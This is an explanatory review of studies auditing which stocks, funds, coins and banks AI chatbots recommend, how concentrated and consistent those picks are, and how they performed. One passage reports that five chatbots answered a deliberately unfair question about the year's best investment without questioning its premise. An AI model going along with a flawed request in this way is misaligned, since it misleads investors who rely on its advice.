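Four models gave Bitcoin the largest share of the money: Qwen 39 percent, Claude and GPT-3.5 35 percent each, and DeepSeek 29 percent. GPT-4o put 25 percent into Ether, the coin of the Ethereum network, and 21 percent into Bitcoin. Every model except Llama put between 40 and 62 percent of the money into the two coins combined, while Llama put in 15 percent.

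The models show no bias towards Bitcoin when compared with market weights. Bitcoin made up more than half the total value of all cryptocurrencies in early 2025, and even Qwen gave it a smaller share than that. If anything, the models over-recommended Ether, which made up around a tenth of the total value but received at least 19 percent from six of the seven models.

Market weight is only a rough baseline, however, because ten in every eleven crypto prompts asked for a particular category. The categories came from the exchange Binance and included payments, meme coins, decentralised finance and coins on the Solana network. Bitcoin plausibly fits four of the ten: payments, infrastructure, "layer 1/layer 2" (base networks and the systems built on them) and proof of work (coins that computers earn by doing calculations). Prompts for those four categories and prompts without a category make up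 45 percent of the total. Claude answered almost every prompt and named Bitcoin in about 62 percent of its answers, so it must have named Bitcoin in at least three in ten answers to requests for the other six categories. That is milder than Qwen naming Apple to people who asked for smaller companies, and some of it may be defensible, since a cautious adviser might well add Bitcoin to a handful of meme coins.

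Gemini put 31 percent of its cryptocurrency money into USDC, more than into any other cryptocurrency. USDC is a stablecoin, which means its issuer tries to keep its price fixed, usually at one US dollar, by holding reserves of cash and safe bonds. People who buy it therefore don't expect the price to rise. It suits a cautious person who insists on cryptocurrency, but an insured savings account is safer and pays interest. In March 2023, USDC briefly fell below 90 cents because some of its reserves were in a bank that had failed. Stablecoins as a group received 37 percent of Gemini's cryptocurrency money and at least 24 percent of Llama's.

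The 31 percent overstates how often people would see USDC. Gemini's answers contained only 1.13 coins on average, and USDC had 14.4 percent of the mentions, so it appeared in at most 16 percent of answers. It could have received 31 percent of the money allocated to coins only if Gemini allocated about half of the budgets, or less, to coins. Gemini also refused 44 percent of crypto requests, so fewer than one in ten people who asked would have seen USDC recommended.

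When Gemini did recommend a coin, it usually recommended only one, which exposed the client's whole crypto budget to a single product, even though Gemini named 305 different coins across all its answers. Llama recommended nearly five coins per answer, and no coin received more than 12 percent of the money overall. The largest share went to BNB, the coin associated with Binance.

Some of the names look like errors, as BSJF did among the stocks. GPT-3.5 put 1.5 percent of the money into "POW", the prompts' abbreviation for proof of work, so the model may have repeated the category as if it were a coin. Qwen put 3 percent into "USD", presumably ordinary dollars. Llama put nearly 5 percent into BUSD, a stablecoin whose issuer had stopped creating new coins in 2023 on a regulator's orders.

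### Savings accounts

GPT-3.5 put 17 percent of the money in its leading bank, and the other six models put between 8.6 and 9.9 percent in theirs. The leading bank was Citibank for four of the seven models, Capital One for two, and Ally, an online bank, for GPT-4o.

The savings prompts asked for a ranked list of banks, even when they mentioned a budget, and Zhi and colleagues converted the ranks into shares of money to get these amounts. The exact percentages therefore depend on their conversion rule, which matters much more here than it did for stocks.

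The top shares are also low largely because the lists were long. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models gave between eight and eleven names per answer. If a model gave every saver the same ten banks in equal amounts, each bank would have 10 percent of the money, about what the leading banks had in the audit. The real lists varied, but they also repeated banks. Capital One had 14.3 percent of Claude's mentions. With nearly eleven names per answer, that is about one and a half mentions per answer, so Claude must often have listed two Capital One accounts for the same person.

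The models also preferred different types of bank. GPT-3.5 put 63 percent of the money into Citibank, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, four huge banks with branches. Qwen also leaned towards branch banks, while Claude, Llama and GPT-4o gave more to online banks and brands such as Ally, Discover and Marcus by Goldman Sachs. This difference matters more to a saver than any concentration index, because big American branch banks usually pay far less interest on ordinary savings than online banks do. A saver who needs only one account loses nothing if everybody else gets the same suggestion, provided the rate is good.

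Two of the researchers merged the banks' names by hand but missed a few. HSBC Holdings and HSBC Direct both appear on Llama's list of most-mentioned banks. Qwen put 5 percent of its savings money into SunTrust, which merged with another bank in 2019 to form Truist.

### Why money and mentions differ

A product's share of the money can be well above or below its share of mentions. All seven models mentioned Ether more than any other coin, but only one gave it the most money. Cardano's coin, ADA, had 16.5 percent of GPT-3.5's mentions but only 8.7 percent of its money.

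Zhi and colleagues attribute such gaps to products that chatbots name but allocate zero dollars. Splitting the budget unequally has a similar effect, since a coin that usually gets the smallest share will have many mentions but little money.

Answer length also affects the gap between a company's share of mentions and its share of the money. Zhi and colleagues count each answer's budget once, but a long list adds more mentions than a short one. If one answer lists five Vanguard funds and another puts everything into a single T. Rowe Price fund, Vanguard gets five of the six mentions but only half of the money. Something like this probably explains Qwen's results for funds, where Vanguard had 66 percent of mentions and 43 percent of the money. Zhi and colleagues write that the two measures align fairly well for funds, which is true of Gemini but hardly of Qwen.

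### Which asset class is the most concentrated?

Zhi and colleagues conclude that stocks show the strongest bias, because they have the highest average Gini index. The order is different on the other measures. The top shares, effective numbers and names per answer in the table below are calculated from the audit's tables.

| Asset class | What counts as one product | Average Gini index, by amount | Top product's share of the money, lowest to highest model | Average top share | Effective number of products | Average number of different names | Average names per answer |
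|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Company or ticker | 0.95 | 13–32% | 21% | 6–28 | 1,189 | 4.9 |
| Mutual funds | Fund company | 0.93 | 24–90% | 48% | 1–6 | 47 | 3.8 |
| Cryptocurrencies | Coin | 0.93 | 12–39% | 29% | 5–22 | 181 | 2.5 |
| Savings accounts | Bank | 0.94 | 9–17% | 10% | 9–26 | 432 | 9.1 |

Funds are by far the most concentrated category by top share. Savings accounts are the least concentrated by that measure, although they have the second-highest Gini index. The four Gini averages are so close that their ranking would mean little even if the index suited the purpose.

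Gemini's answers show most clearly why Gini indexes are hard to compare when the number of providers differs. Its savings answers score 0.98, although the top bank receives only 9 percent of the money. Its fund answers score lower, at 0.90, although Vanguard receives 90 percent. This happens because Gemini named 1,269 banks but only 12 fund companies. With 12 names, the index can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92, even if one company receives all the money. With 1,269 names, the limit is above 0.999, and the hundreds of banks that Gemini named only occasionally raise the score.

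Dividing each score by its maximum to correct for this gives about 0.98 in both cases, so the corrected index still doesn't separate a model that put nearly all the money into one company from one that gave its favourite bank an eleventh. The effective number of products does separate them, at about 1.2 for Gemini's funds and between 19 and 26 for its banks.

The ranking also depends on what counts as one product. If Zhi and colleagues had counted each Vanguard fund separately, the top fund's share would have been smaller and the list of funds longer. If they had grouped stocks by industry, technology would have had a much larger share than Apple did.

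A client with one or two broad Vanguard funds is better diversified than one with a handful of stocks, so ranking product types by how concentrated the recommendations are does not show which ones harm clients most. Concentration on Vanguard mostly matters to Vanguard's competitors.

### Do the models agree with one another?

The highest overlap between any two models' lists of names was 0.48 for fund companies, 0.38 for coins and 0.27 for banks, compared with 0.39 for stocks.

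As with stocks, these figures mostly reflect rarely named products and lists of different lengths. Overlap is usually defined as the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names across both lists. If that definition applies here, the overlap between Gemini's 12 fund companies and Claude's 100 would be only 0.12 even if Claude had named all 12.

Some models allocate money similarly. By the same top-ten calculation as for stocks, GPT-3.5's and Qwen's allocations overlap by at least 83 percent for funds and 79 percent for cryptocurrencies, and Claude's and Llama's overlap by at least 59 percent for savings accounts. Other pairs overlap much less, such as Gemini and Llama at about 30 percent for funds, because Gemini put nearly all the fund money in Vanguard and Llama didn't.

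A user who asked a second chatbot would often have got the same leading fund companies and cryptocurrencies, but different names among the rarer recommendations. A second opinion would have helped more with savings, because Claude recommended online banks more often than GPT-3.5 did, and branch banks less often.

### What newer chatbots recommend

There is little evidence on current models. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit's fund, crypto or savings tests, and most of the newer figures come from companies that sell marketing services or software to the brands they measure. These companies benefit from showing that chatbots name only a few brands.

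The best study on funds is *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the MIT research on ordinary users' prompts. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 prompts written by about 950 American adults and did not ask it to name products. Vanguard's products appeared in only 7 percent of answers, and coins such as Bitcoin or Ether in 1.9 percent. High-yield savings accounts, as a type of account, appeared in 59 percent. In the audit, the models had to name a fund, and most of them averaged about two Vanguard funds per answer. The format of the question probably accounts for most of the difference, although the models also differed and GPT-5.2 had to keep its answers to 200 words, which left less room for brand names. De Silva considers the unrequested Vanguard and Fidelity funds reasonable recommendations, according to *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost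 Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026).

Chatbots still strongly favour certain funds when users ask for names. For *US Index trackers* (2026), a marketing firm asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews up to 100 times each for five low-cost funds that track the whole American stock market. VTI, Vanguard's total-market fund, came first in 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers, 71 percent of Gemini's and all of Google's. The main alternatives were funds from Fidelity and Schwab. All three funds own practically the same companies, so the choice between them would make little difference to a client. The firm's count also seems incomplete, because the prompt asked for five funds but the published percentages add up to fewer than two and a half per answer.

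A British version of the test, *UK Index trackers* (2026), found only 13 percent consistency for the fund named most often, an S&P 500 fund from iShares. The British prompt asked for a tracker "for long-term growth" and didn't specify the whole market, so more funds fit the request. The low figure therefore may not mean that chatbots have weaker favourites in Britain.

#### Coins

The newer work on cryptocurrencies mostly compares Bitcoin with other kinds of asset rather than with other coins. In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) had nine recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.3, rank eight assets: cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills, gold, Bitcoin, Ether, an S&P 500 fund and residential property. Wu changed the purpose of the ranking but kept the list the same, with ten repetitions for each model and purpose.

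| Purpose of the ranking | Bitcoin's average rank out of 8 | Answers with Bitcoin in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.1 | 2% |
| Store of value | 5.4 | 25% |
| Reliable money | 5.0 | 9% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.6 | 58% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.1 | 66% |
| Investment return | 3.0 | 77% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.5 | 97% |
| Use by an autonomous economic agent | 1.2 | 100% |

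The same models ranked Bitcoin near the top or near the bottom depending on the question. The rows on returns and diversification are the most relevant to an investor, and in those the models ranked Bitcoin fairly high. But a high rank is not a recommendation to buy, and GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned any coin when ordinary people asked for advice. The repetitions changed only the order of the assets and kept the models' randomness at zero, so the repetitions are a weak test of how answers vary in normal use.

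Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* reports that 36 models chose Bitcoin in 48.3 percent of 9,072 scenarios, stablecoins in 33.2 percent and other cryptocurrencies in only 4.2 percent. The institute asked the models to choose money as autonomous agents, the framing under which Wu found Bitcoin in the top three every time. We can infer little from this about what a chatbot would tell a person with savings to invest. Ether was prominent in the audit, but the models rarely chose it when the question was about money.

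#### Banks

ChatGPT appears to have kept favouring the same banks. EMARKETER's *AI Visibility Index* (2026) lists the leading brands in ChatGPT's answers about bank accounts in early 2026 as Ally (73 percent), Capital One (69), Discover (52), Marcus (46) and Synchrony (26). GPT-4o mentioned the same five banks most in the audit's savings answers, in a slightly different order.

Backbase's *The Compressed Market* (2026) seems to contradict this. In July 2026, Backbase, which sells banking software, collected 6,881 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 28 questions about American banks. Five brands took 70.2 percent of all mentions. But on questions about savings accounts and interest rates, Chase led with only 14.2 percent of answers, followed by Ally with 12.2 percent.

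The low savings figures are probably an undercount. Backbase ran the same questions once for each of 82 institutions, and each time it looked only for that institution and a list of its competitors. When it was looking for Capital One, it found the bank in 47.6 percent of answers. Across all 82 runs, Capital One's share of mentions works out to about 9 percent of answers, although the questions were identical, so most of its appearances must have gone uncounted. Backbase describes its concentration figures as conservative, but missing names could just as easily make the top five look more dominant than they are.

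Comparing the questions is more useful, since the undercount affects all of them. Chase appeared in 45 percent of answers about the best bank overall, three times as often as in answers about savings. Ally appeared most often in answers about low fees, at 39 percent. A saver who asks for low fees is therefore likely to see different banks from one who asks for the best bank.

Consumer bodies have mostly tested whether chatbots' answers are correct. Which?, the British consumer organisation, tested the accuracy of five chatbots on 15 common money questions, but didn't measure how often they named particular products. One of its writers, Jenkin (2026), did report which providers were named in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, a small test of the free version of ChatGPT. Asked where to deposit £25,000, ChatGPT said the top rate was 4.5 percent, from either Chase or Marcus. Chase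 did pay that, including a temporary bonus, but Marcus paid 3.75 percent. Someone who put the whole sum into Marcus would have earned about £188 a year less than expected. When Jenkin repeated the question, the information and its sources changed each time.

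## Stock picks collected daily from newer chatbots

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected stock picks every day starting in August 2025, using the kind of request they expected from an untrained household investor. They used a newer group of chatbots than the seven-model audit did: ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

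From 22 August, the researchers asked chatbots for a portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over one year. From 23 September, starting with ChatGPT 5.0, they also asked chatbots to manage an existing portfolio from day to day. Most of the detailed figures below come from a summary of the paper in the online library Altiorem. ThinkAdvisor, a publication for financial advisers, quotes several of the main findings directly from the paper.

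### Recording the picks in advance

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot in 2026 which stocks looked best in January 2023. The model learned from text written after that date, and a lot of it describes how Nvidia's share price multiplied. The model can therefore name Nvidia without any skill at picking stocks, and telling it to ignore everything after 2022 won't reliably stop it from using what it learned. Finance researchers call this look-ahead bias.

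Carlin and colleagues avoided it by recording each day's picks before the returns happened. This also stops researchers from testing many past periods and reporting the one that worked. Chen and Pu (2026) collected picks daily from April 2025 for a separate study, *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. They point out that nobody can recreate such data later, because the models and the information on the web will have changed.

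There are easier ways to limit hindsight. *ChatGPT-based Investment Portfolio Selection* (2023) built its portfolios with data from before September 2021 and tested them on later returns, which works only if the model's training text stops there and the model can't search the web. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules*, hid the companies' names and the dates so that the models couldn't recognise either. But a test without names can't show whether chatbots favour particular companies.

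### What the chatbots chose

ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty stocks, mostly large technology companies, and put 18 to 20 percent of the money into Nvidia throughout the period. That is far more stocks than the three or four GPT-4o listed per answer in the audit. But with 19 percent in one company, the portfolio is only about as diversified as one with 14 equal holdings, even if the other nineteen stocks split the rest evenly. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended a median of only 4.5 stocks, close to its predecessor's average of 4.1 in the audit.

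Nvidia's share was about two and a half times its market weight. Chen and Pu's data cover the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large American companies. These companies were worth an average of 66 billion dollars each, or about 66 trillion in total. Nvidia, the most valuable, peaked at about 5 trillion dollars, or 7.6 percent of that total.

This reverses the audit's result, in which most models gave Nvidia less than its market weight. The newer models were presumably trained on more recent text, which mentions Nvidia often. But the prompts also differed, since most of those in the audit asked for smaller companies and these asked for winners.

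Semiconductor companies made up 40.9 percent of the chatbots' portfolios on average, and many sectors of the economy were missing, so even holding twenty stocks gave limited protection.

The portfolios were also very sensitive to the market as a whole. The usual measure of this is beta,

$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_p, r_m)}{\text{Var}(r_m)}$$

where *r* is the return of the portfolio (*p*) or the market (*m*). A fund that holds the whole market has a beta of 1. The chatbots' portfolios had an average beta of 1.6, which means that they tended to move 1.6 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. If the market fell by 20 percent, someone who had invested 10,000 dollars this way could expect to lose about 3,200 dollars rather than 2,000.

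On 2 January 2026 the researchers added a prompt that asked for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1. The chatbots then recommended portfolios with betas near the top of that range. So a user can get a less risky portfolio by asking for a lower beta, but most household investors have probably never heard of the term.

ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated over time, and the portfolios of other companies' models appeared to do the same. Price changes could explain some of this, since a holding that rises faster than the others becomes a larger share of the portfolio unless the chatbot sells some of it. But the chatbots traded every day, so they had many chances to sell.

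### News coverage or company size?

The companies in the portfolios had an average of 156,800 news articles each, compared with 16,500 for the average company in Compustat, a database of company accounts. Carlin and colleagues conclude that the chatbots choose stocks mainly by how much media attention companies receive.

The evidence for this is a fractional logit regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1, such as a stock's share of a portfolio. It estimates how that share changes with media attention when the other variables stay the same. This can show that attention helps predict the picks but not that the articles caused them, mainly because of company size. Large firms get more media and analyst coverage, so language models have more text about them (CFA Institute, 2026).

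The chosen companies were about 15 times as large as the average company. Altiorem's summary gives their average market value as $289.3 million, against $18.9 million for the full sample, but these figures must be in billions, since Nvidia alone was worth trillions. The chosen companies had nine and a half times as many news articles as the average company, fewer than the 15 times expected if coverage rose in proportion to size. Size alone could therefore explain the gap in coverage, so the evidence for an effect of attention has to come from the regression.

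The regression has little data for separating the effects of size and news coverage among the largest companies, because no company is as large as Nvidia and also obscure. Its estimates there depend on assumptions about how the two effects add up. Past returns are another possible explanation, because a company whose share price has doubled gets written about, and a chatbot that favours recent winners will then appear to favour companies in the news. To separate these explanations, researchers need experiments that change the coverage or the name while everything else stays the same.

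Chen and Pu's results suggest that company size matters less when the model doesn't have to come up with the stocks itself. Each night they asked one leading American chatbot, with web search on, to score every stock in the Russell 1000 from −5 to 5. The scores for the next day correlated only weakly with market value (0.16). But a correlation across a thousand companies could hide high scores for the few largest, and the index contains no really small companies.

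### Why the extra returns faded

Over six months, the chatbots' picks returned 1.748 percentage points more than the S&P 500, or about $175 more on a $10,000 investment. The difference was statistically significant.

The high beta could account for all 1.748 points of outperformance. In a rising market, a portfolio with a beta of 1.6 should outperform by about 0.6 times the market's return above cash. If the market beat cash by only 2.9 percent over the six months, the portfolio would have outperformed by that much without any skill.

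Carlin and colleagues used a different adjustment, which Daniel and colleagues published in 1997. It compares each stock's return with that of companies of similar size, with a similar book-to-market ratio for their industry and similar returns over the previous year. This matters because the chatbots favoured large companies whose shares were expensive relative to book value and already rising, and such companies may have done well in general. After this adjustment, the excess return fell to 0.644 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

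People who followed the picks would still have beaten the index before costs. But they could have had most of the gain from any broad selection of similar companies, without putting a fifth of their money in Nvidia.

The period is also too short to rule out some skill. The paper is dated April 2026, so it can include complete six-month returns only for picks made before about November 2025, and none for ChatGPT 5.2, which came out in December 2025. Picks from consecutive days share almost all of their six months, so the results describe roughly one stretch of the market. The paper's standard errors allow for this overlap, but they can't show how the picks would perform in a different market.

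Trading costs make the actively managed portfolios look worse. Daily turnover ranged from 3.13 percent of the portfolio for ChatGPT 5.0 to 9.05 percent for Claude. Over 250 trading days, Claude would replace the whole portfolio about 23 times. If every purchase and every sale costs 0.1 percent of the amount traded, that comes to about 4.5 percent of the portfolio a year, compared with 1.6 percent for ChatGPT 5.0. (Altiorem's summary also gives implied holding periods of 1.30 days for Claude and 5.08 for Gemini. Claude's is hard to reconcile with its turnover, since replacing 9 percent a day implies an average holding of about eleven days.)

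In Chen and Pu's test, a portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks, updated daily, gained about 50 percent between April 2025 and January 2026, compared with about 26 percent for the Russell 1000. After adjustment for six standard factors, including size, value and momentum, the portfolio still had an abnormal return of 0.184 percentage points a day, which would be huge if it lasted. However, nine months is a short period, and the advantage shrank quickly when the portfolio included stocks below the very top scores. Households are also unlikely to run an expert-level prompt on a thousand companies every night, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would earn.

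Simpler requests have done less well. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) tested portfolios live over the same months and found that plain conversational prompts produced an average excess return of 0.35 percent a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chon and colleagues report that portfolios from language models struggle to beat the market consistently after adjusting for risk. When Wu and colleagues gave four recent OpenAI models nine figures for each company, none of the models did significantly better than a simple average of the nine.

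### What a request to beat the market invites

The main limit of the daily-pick study is that its prompts asked for stocks that would beat an index within a year. Asking for stocks steered the answers away from funds, and nobody can beat an index by holding it. A chatbot that takes the request literally has to choose something other than the index, and a few volatile stocks are a reasonable choice over one year. Many human stock pickers would answer similarly.

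The results therefore apply to people who ask for winning stocks, and don't show that chatbots recommend twenty technology stocks to someone who asks what to do with their savings. GPT-5.2 rarely named particular products when Choukhmane and colleagues gave it ordinary people's own questions. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) found that investors on one platform moved towards index funds after they began using its AI assistant.

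The format of a request can even determine how widely a model spreads its picks across sectors. In *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction*, Voronina, Romanko and colleagues (2025) told models to choose and weight 20 stocks in each of the S&P 500 sectors tested, so no model could leave out one of those sectors or put everything into chip makers.

The request to beat the market may explain why the portfolios contained big bets, but it doesn't explain why the bets were so similar. Models from four competing companies mostly leaned towards large technology stocks, although an investor can also try to beat the S&P 500 with small, cheap or foreign stocks, or by holding less Nvidia than the index does.

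A good adviser would also question the request before answering it. In December 2025, *What Five AIs Told Me About 2026's Best Investment* (Snowball, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Perplexity which type of investment was likely to return the most in the coming year. Snowball considered the question deliberately unfair because nobody could know the answer and it left out the investor's horizon and needs. All five answered it without challenging the premise. This was one informal test, but it fits what happened when Carlin and colleagues asked for a portfolio to beat the market.

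### How much picks change between runs and wordings

In tests before the main collection, Carlin and colleagues found that the wording and tone of a request made no difference to the answers. Both this result and the variation that Chon and colleagues found can be right, because even a small difference becomes statistically significant with enough repetitions, and a list varies even if Nvidia stays at the top and only the eighteenth stock changes. Chon and colleagues' advice to keep only the stocks that recur also assumes that some do. The 2023 portfolio study had already used a similar method, sending ChatGPT the same request 30 times and recording how often each stock appeared.

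The most precise figures on repetition come from Wu and colleagues. They gave four models the numbers for about fifty large Chinese companies, without names, asked for a score for each company, and selected the ten with the highest scores. They did this for 72 months and ran the whole exercise five times with identical inputs, which gives 720 pairs of lists to compare for each model.

| Model | Average overlap between two lists of ten | Pairs with exactly the same ten stocks |
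|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.5% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 55% |

All four models were very consistent compared with random lists of ten from fifty companies, which would overlap by about 20 percent. But only Astra gave exactly the same list more than half the time. Fixed weighted sums of the nine figures closely matched the models' rankings, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.98.

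This is probably close to a best case for consistency, because the models were given all the data and only had to rank it. A request for "five good stocks" supplies no data, so chance and wording can affect the answer more.

Differences of this size could add to a client's trading costs. Between two identical runs, 5 to 17 percent of the selected stocks changed, at least as much as the 3 to 9 percent of the portfolio that the chatbots traded each day in the daily-pick study. The tasks were different, but some of that daily trading may have been random variation rather than a response to news.

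Chen and Pu's repeated queries show that a user who asks once gets a less reliable score than the average of many answers. They asked about each of 30 stocks roughly 350 times. When they split the answers for each stock and day into two random halves, the averages of the halves had a correlation of 0.94. The single scores in their main dataset had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the averages from the repeated queries.

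The broad split between stocks and other assets also changes little when someone asks again. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), repeating an identical prompt moved the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Bae and Kim (2026) repeatedly gave three models the same investor risk questionnaire. Gemini's answers were highly consistent, while GPT's varied the most.

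Changing a prompt's wording can affect the answers more than repeating the same prompt. In *The Hidden Beta in LLM Recommendations*, Brassart and Edelstein had GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 choose between pairs of assets, such as the S&P 500 and copper, using invented numbers and a short narrative for each. The models followed the numbers in 90 percent of cases when the prompt presented the task as a committee note, but followed the narrative in 63.5 percent when it presented the same evidence as a risk memo. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because Brassart and Edelstein work at a hedge fund that promotes its own research into these sensitivities, and they published the test as a guest article with few details.

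Their last variation is the most relevant to product bias. They told the models that they could draw on previous experience, then made both the numbers and the narrative favour the other asset. The models still chose the S&P 500 in a quarter of cases.

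## Whole portfolios for invented clients

How a client divides money between shares, bonds and cash usually affects how much they can lose more than which companies they invest in. To study how models make this division, researchers invent clients, describe each one to a model and ask for a complete portfolio.

Zhi and colleagues' audit included a simple version of this task, with 450 prompts asking the seven models to divide an investor's money among stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings. Of the 15,750 answers, 14,717 were usable. Qwen-Plus put 65 percent of the money into mutual funds, GPT-4o favoured savings, and GPT-3.5 gave its largest share to stocks. All seven gave the least to cryptocurrencies.

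Zhi and colleagues suggest that the models may differ in their tolerance for risk, but the four categories are too broad to show this. A mutual fund can hold government bonds or small technology companies, so Qwen's 65 percent in funds could be cautious or risky. Savings are the only clearly safe choice because bonds have no separate category. No client in the audit wanted high risk, so GPT-4o's preference for savings may be reasonable. The low share for cryptocurrencies also suits these clients.

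### Too risky or generally suitable?

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, conclude that chatbots expose private investors to extra risk. They gave GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and an early Gemini a request that an ordinary person might type. The client was 15, 30 or 50 years old, had 10,000 dollars to invest and was willing to take few, some or a lot of risks. The prompt asked for a table of products to buy, with their names, ticker symbols and how much to put into each. Ten runs for each combination of age, risk level and chatbot produced 270 portfolios.

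Winder and colleagues then looked up what the recommended funds held and compared the portfolios with Vanguard's Total World Stock fund, which owns shares from all over the world.

| Measure | What it captures | Chatbots' portfolios | World fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical risk | Share of the stock money in American companies | Over 93% | 59% |
| Sector risk | Concentration in a few industries | Over 5 points more in technology, over 8 more in consumer cyclicals (such as car makers) | – |
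| Trend chasing | Money in the three stocks that investors traded most in the previous three months | Up to 27.9% | 9% |
| Active investment | Money in single stocks or actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% |
| Expenses | Yearly fund fees | Significantly higher | 0.07% |

The most heavily traded stocks usually belong to famous companies, so the trend-chasing measure probably captures much the same favourites the audit found.

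None of the five measures covers the most obvious kind of risk, which is how much the value of the whole portfolio swings. The world fund is all shares, so it would be a poor choice for a 50-year-old who wants to avoid risk. Copilot put over 46 percent of cautious clients' money into government bond funds, and the sector measure counted this as extra concentration. In a crash, a client with that portfolio would probably lose much less than one with the world fund, the supposedly safer benchmark.

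*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results. The researchers asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 investors who differed in risk preferences, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. They conclude that the models can generally give suitable advice, and that the portfolios' past performance was on par with that of professionally managed ones. Larger models adapted their portfolios to the client more than smaller ones did. Some results suggested home bias, or investing too much in one's own country, but there was no evidence of gender discrimination.

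The two studies disagree mainly because they use different standards. Winder and colleagues compare every client's portfolio with the same cheap, passive fund, so any individual stock or extra fee counts against the chatbot. Fieberg and colleagues ask whether the portfolio changes sensibly with the client and how it would have performed compared with professional portfolios. A portfolio can easily meet the second standard and fail the first, for example if it holds more bonds for cautious clients but only U.S. stocks.

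The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Both found that portfolios changed with the client's appetite for risk. In the study by Winder and colleagues, trend chasing fell as low as 0.67 percent for cautious clients, compared with 38 percent for those who wanted a lot of risk. Their performance results were also partly reassuring. Over the 18 months to January 2025, the volatility-adjusted returns of ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios did not differ significantly from the world fund's, though Copilot's were worse. Winder and colleagues attributed the good results to a boom in technology shares, which is plausible.

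Newer models don't explain the disagreement either. Winder and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 90 new portfolios showed the same kinds of excess, with even higher sector concentration and fees.

In another test, the invented clients told ChatGPT that they wanted to invest in a socially responsible way. ChatGPT put less into American shares, but moved a lot of money into utilities and raised the proportion of single stocks and active funds by over 29 percentage points. These portfolios had higher fees, but their average rating for environmental, social and governance standards did not improve significantly.

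### A thousand clients and twenty products

Ross and Lo measured how much of a client's situation a model uses. They invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings from nothing to about $8.2 million. The profiles also covered debts, dependants, goals, investment experience, timeline and risk tolerance. They used Latin hypercube sampling to spread the values across each range and keep the characteristics nearly independent, so a client's age barely predicts income. This helps separate the effect of each characteristic, but it also creates some unlikely clients, such as 25-year-olds with millions in savings.

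The researchers asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 (the full model and the smaller Mini and Nano) to build a portfolio for each client from a fixed menu of 20 products. The menu included savings accounts, several kinds of bond, four index funds, target-date retirement funds, growth stocks, gold, cryptocurrency and a college savings plan.

The study can't show which products a model would name unprompted, because the menu didn't name any companies, banks or coins. A model that always suggests Vanguard and one that never does would both have to answer "Index Funds – S&P 500". The results instead concern how similar the mixes of assets are for people with different lives.

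| Model | HHI | HHI with web search | Similarity between clients | Similarity with web search | Money two clients have in common, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 41%, 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 50%, 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 55%, 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 53%, 60% |

The last column converts the average weighted Jaccard similarity into the approximate share of money that two clients hold in the same products.

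The HHI figures must be sums over the 20 products, although the paper's formula sums over asset classes. Ross and Lo group the products into seven classes, and a portfolio split among seven classes can't have an HHI below 1/7, or about 0.143. GPT-4o's average with web search is 0.13, which is too low for rounding to explain.

An HHI of 0.17 to 0.20 would mean excellent diversification across seven classes, but across products it means the portfolios were about as concentrated as five or six equal holdings. That concentration is hard to judge because the index ignores what each product contains. A client with everything in a target-date fund, which holds a mix of shares and bonds, would get the worst possible score.

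The similarity figures are more worrying. Two portfolios of five equal holdings drawn at random from twenty products would have 25 percent of their money in common on average. The models' portfolios had between 41 and 55 percent in common, even though Ross and Lo had made the clients as varied as possible. But random portfolios would be bad advice, and some products suit almost everyone, so we can't say how much overlap is too much without human advisers' portfolios for the same clients.

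### Finding out which facts a model used

A chatbot's explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it chose a portfolio, because the chatbot can mention a client's age even if age didn't affect its choice. Ross and Lo therefore trained a surrogate model, a much simpler statistical model that predicts the chatbot's portfolios from the client's profile.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a client is 62, earns 60,000 dollars, wants her money within five years and describes herself as an aggressive investor. GPT-4o puts 75 percent of her money into shares. The surrogate was not trained on her portfolio. In the portfolios it was trained on, aggressive investors get 72 percent in shares on average, and those with short timelines get slightly less. It predicts 70 percent for her, which is 5 points too low. If we change her age to 30, the prediction rises only to 73 percent. If we instead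 change "aggressive" to "conservative", it drops to 20 percent.

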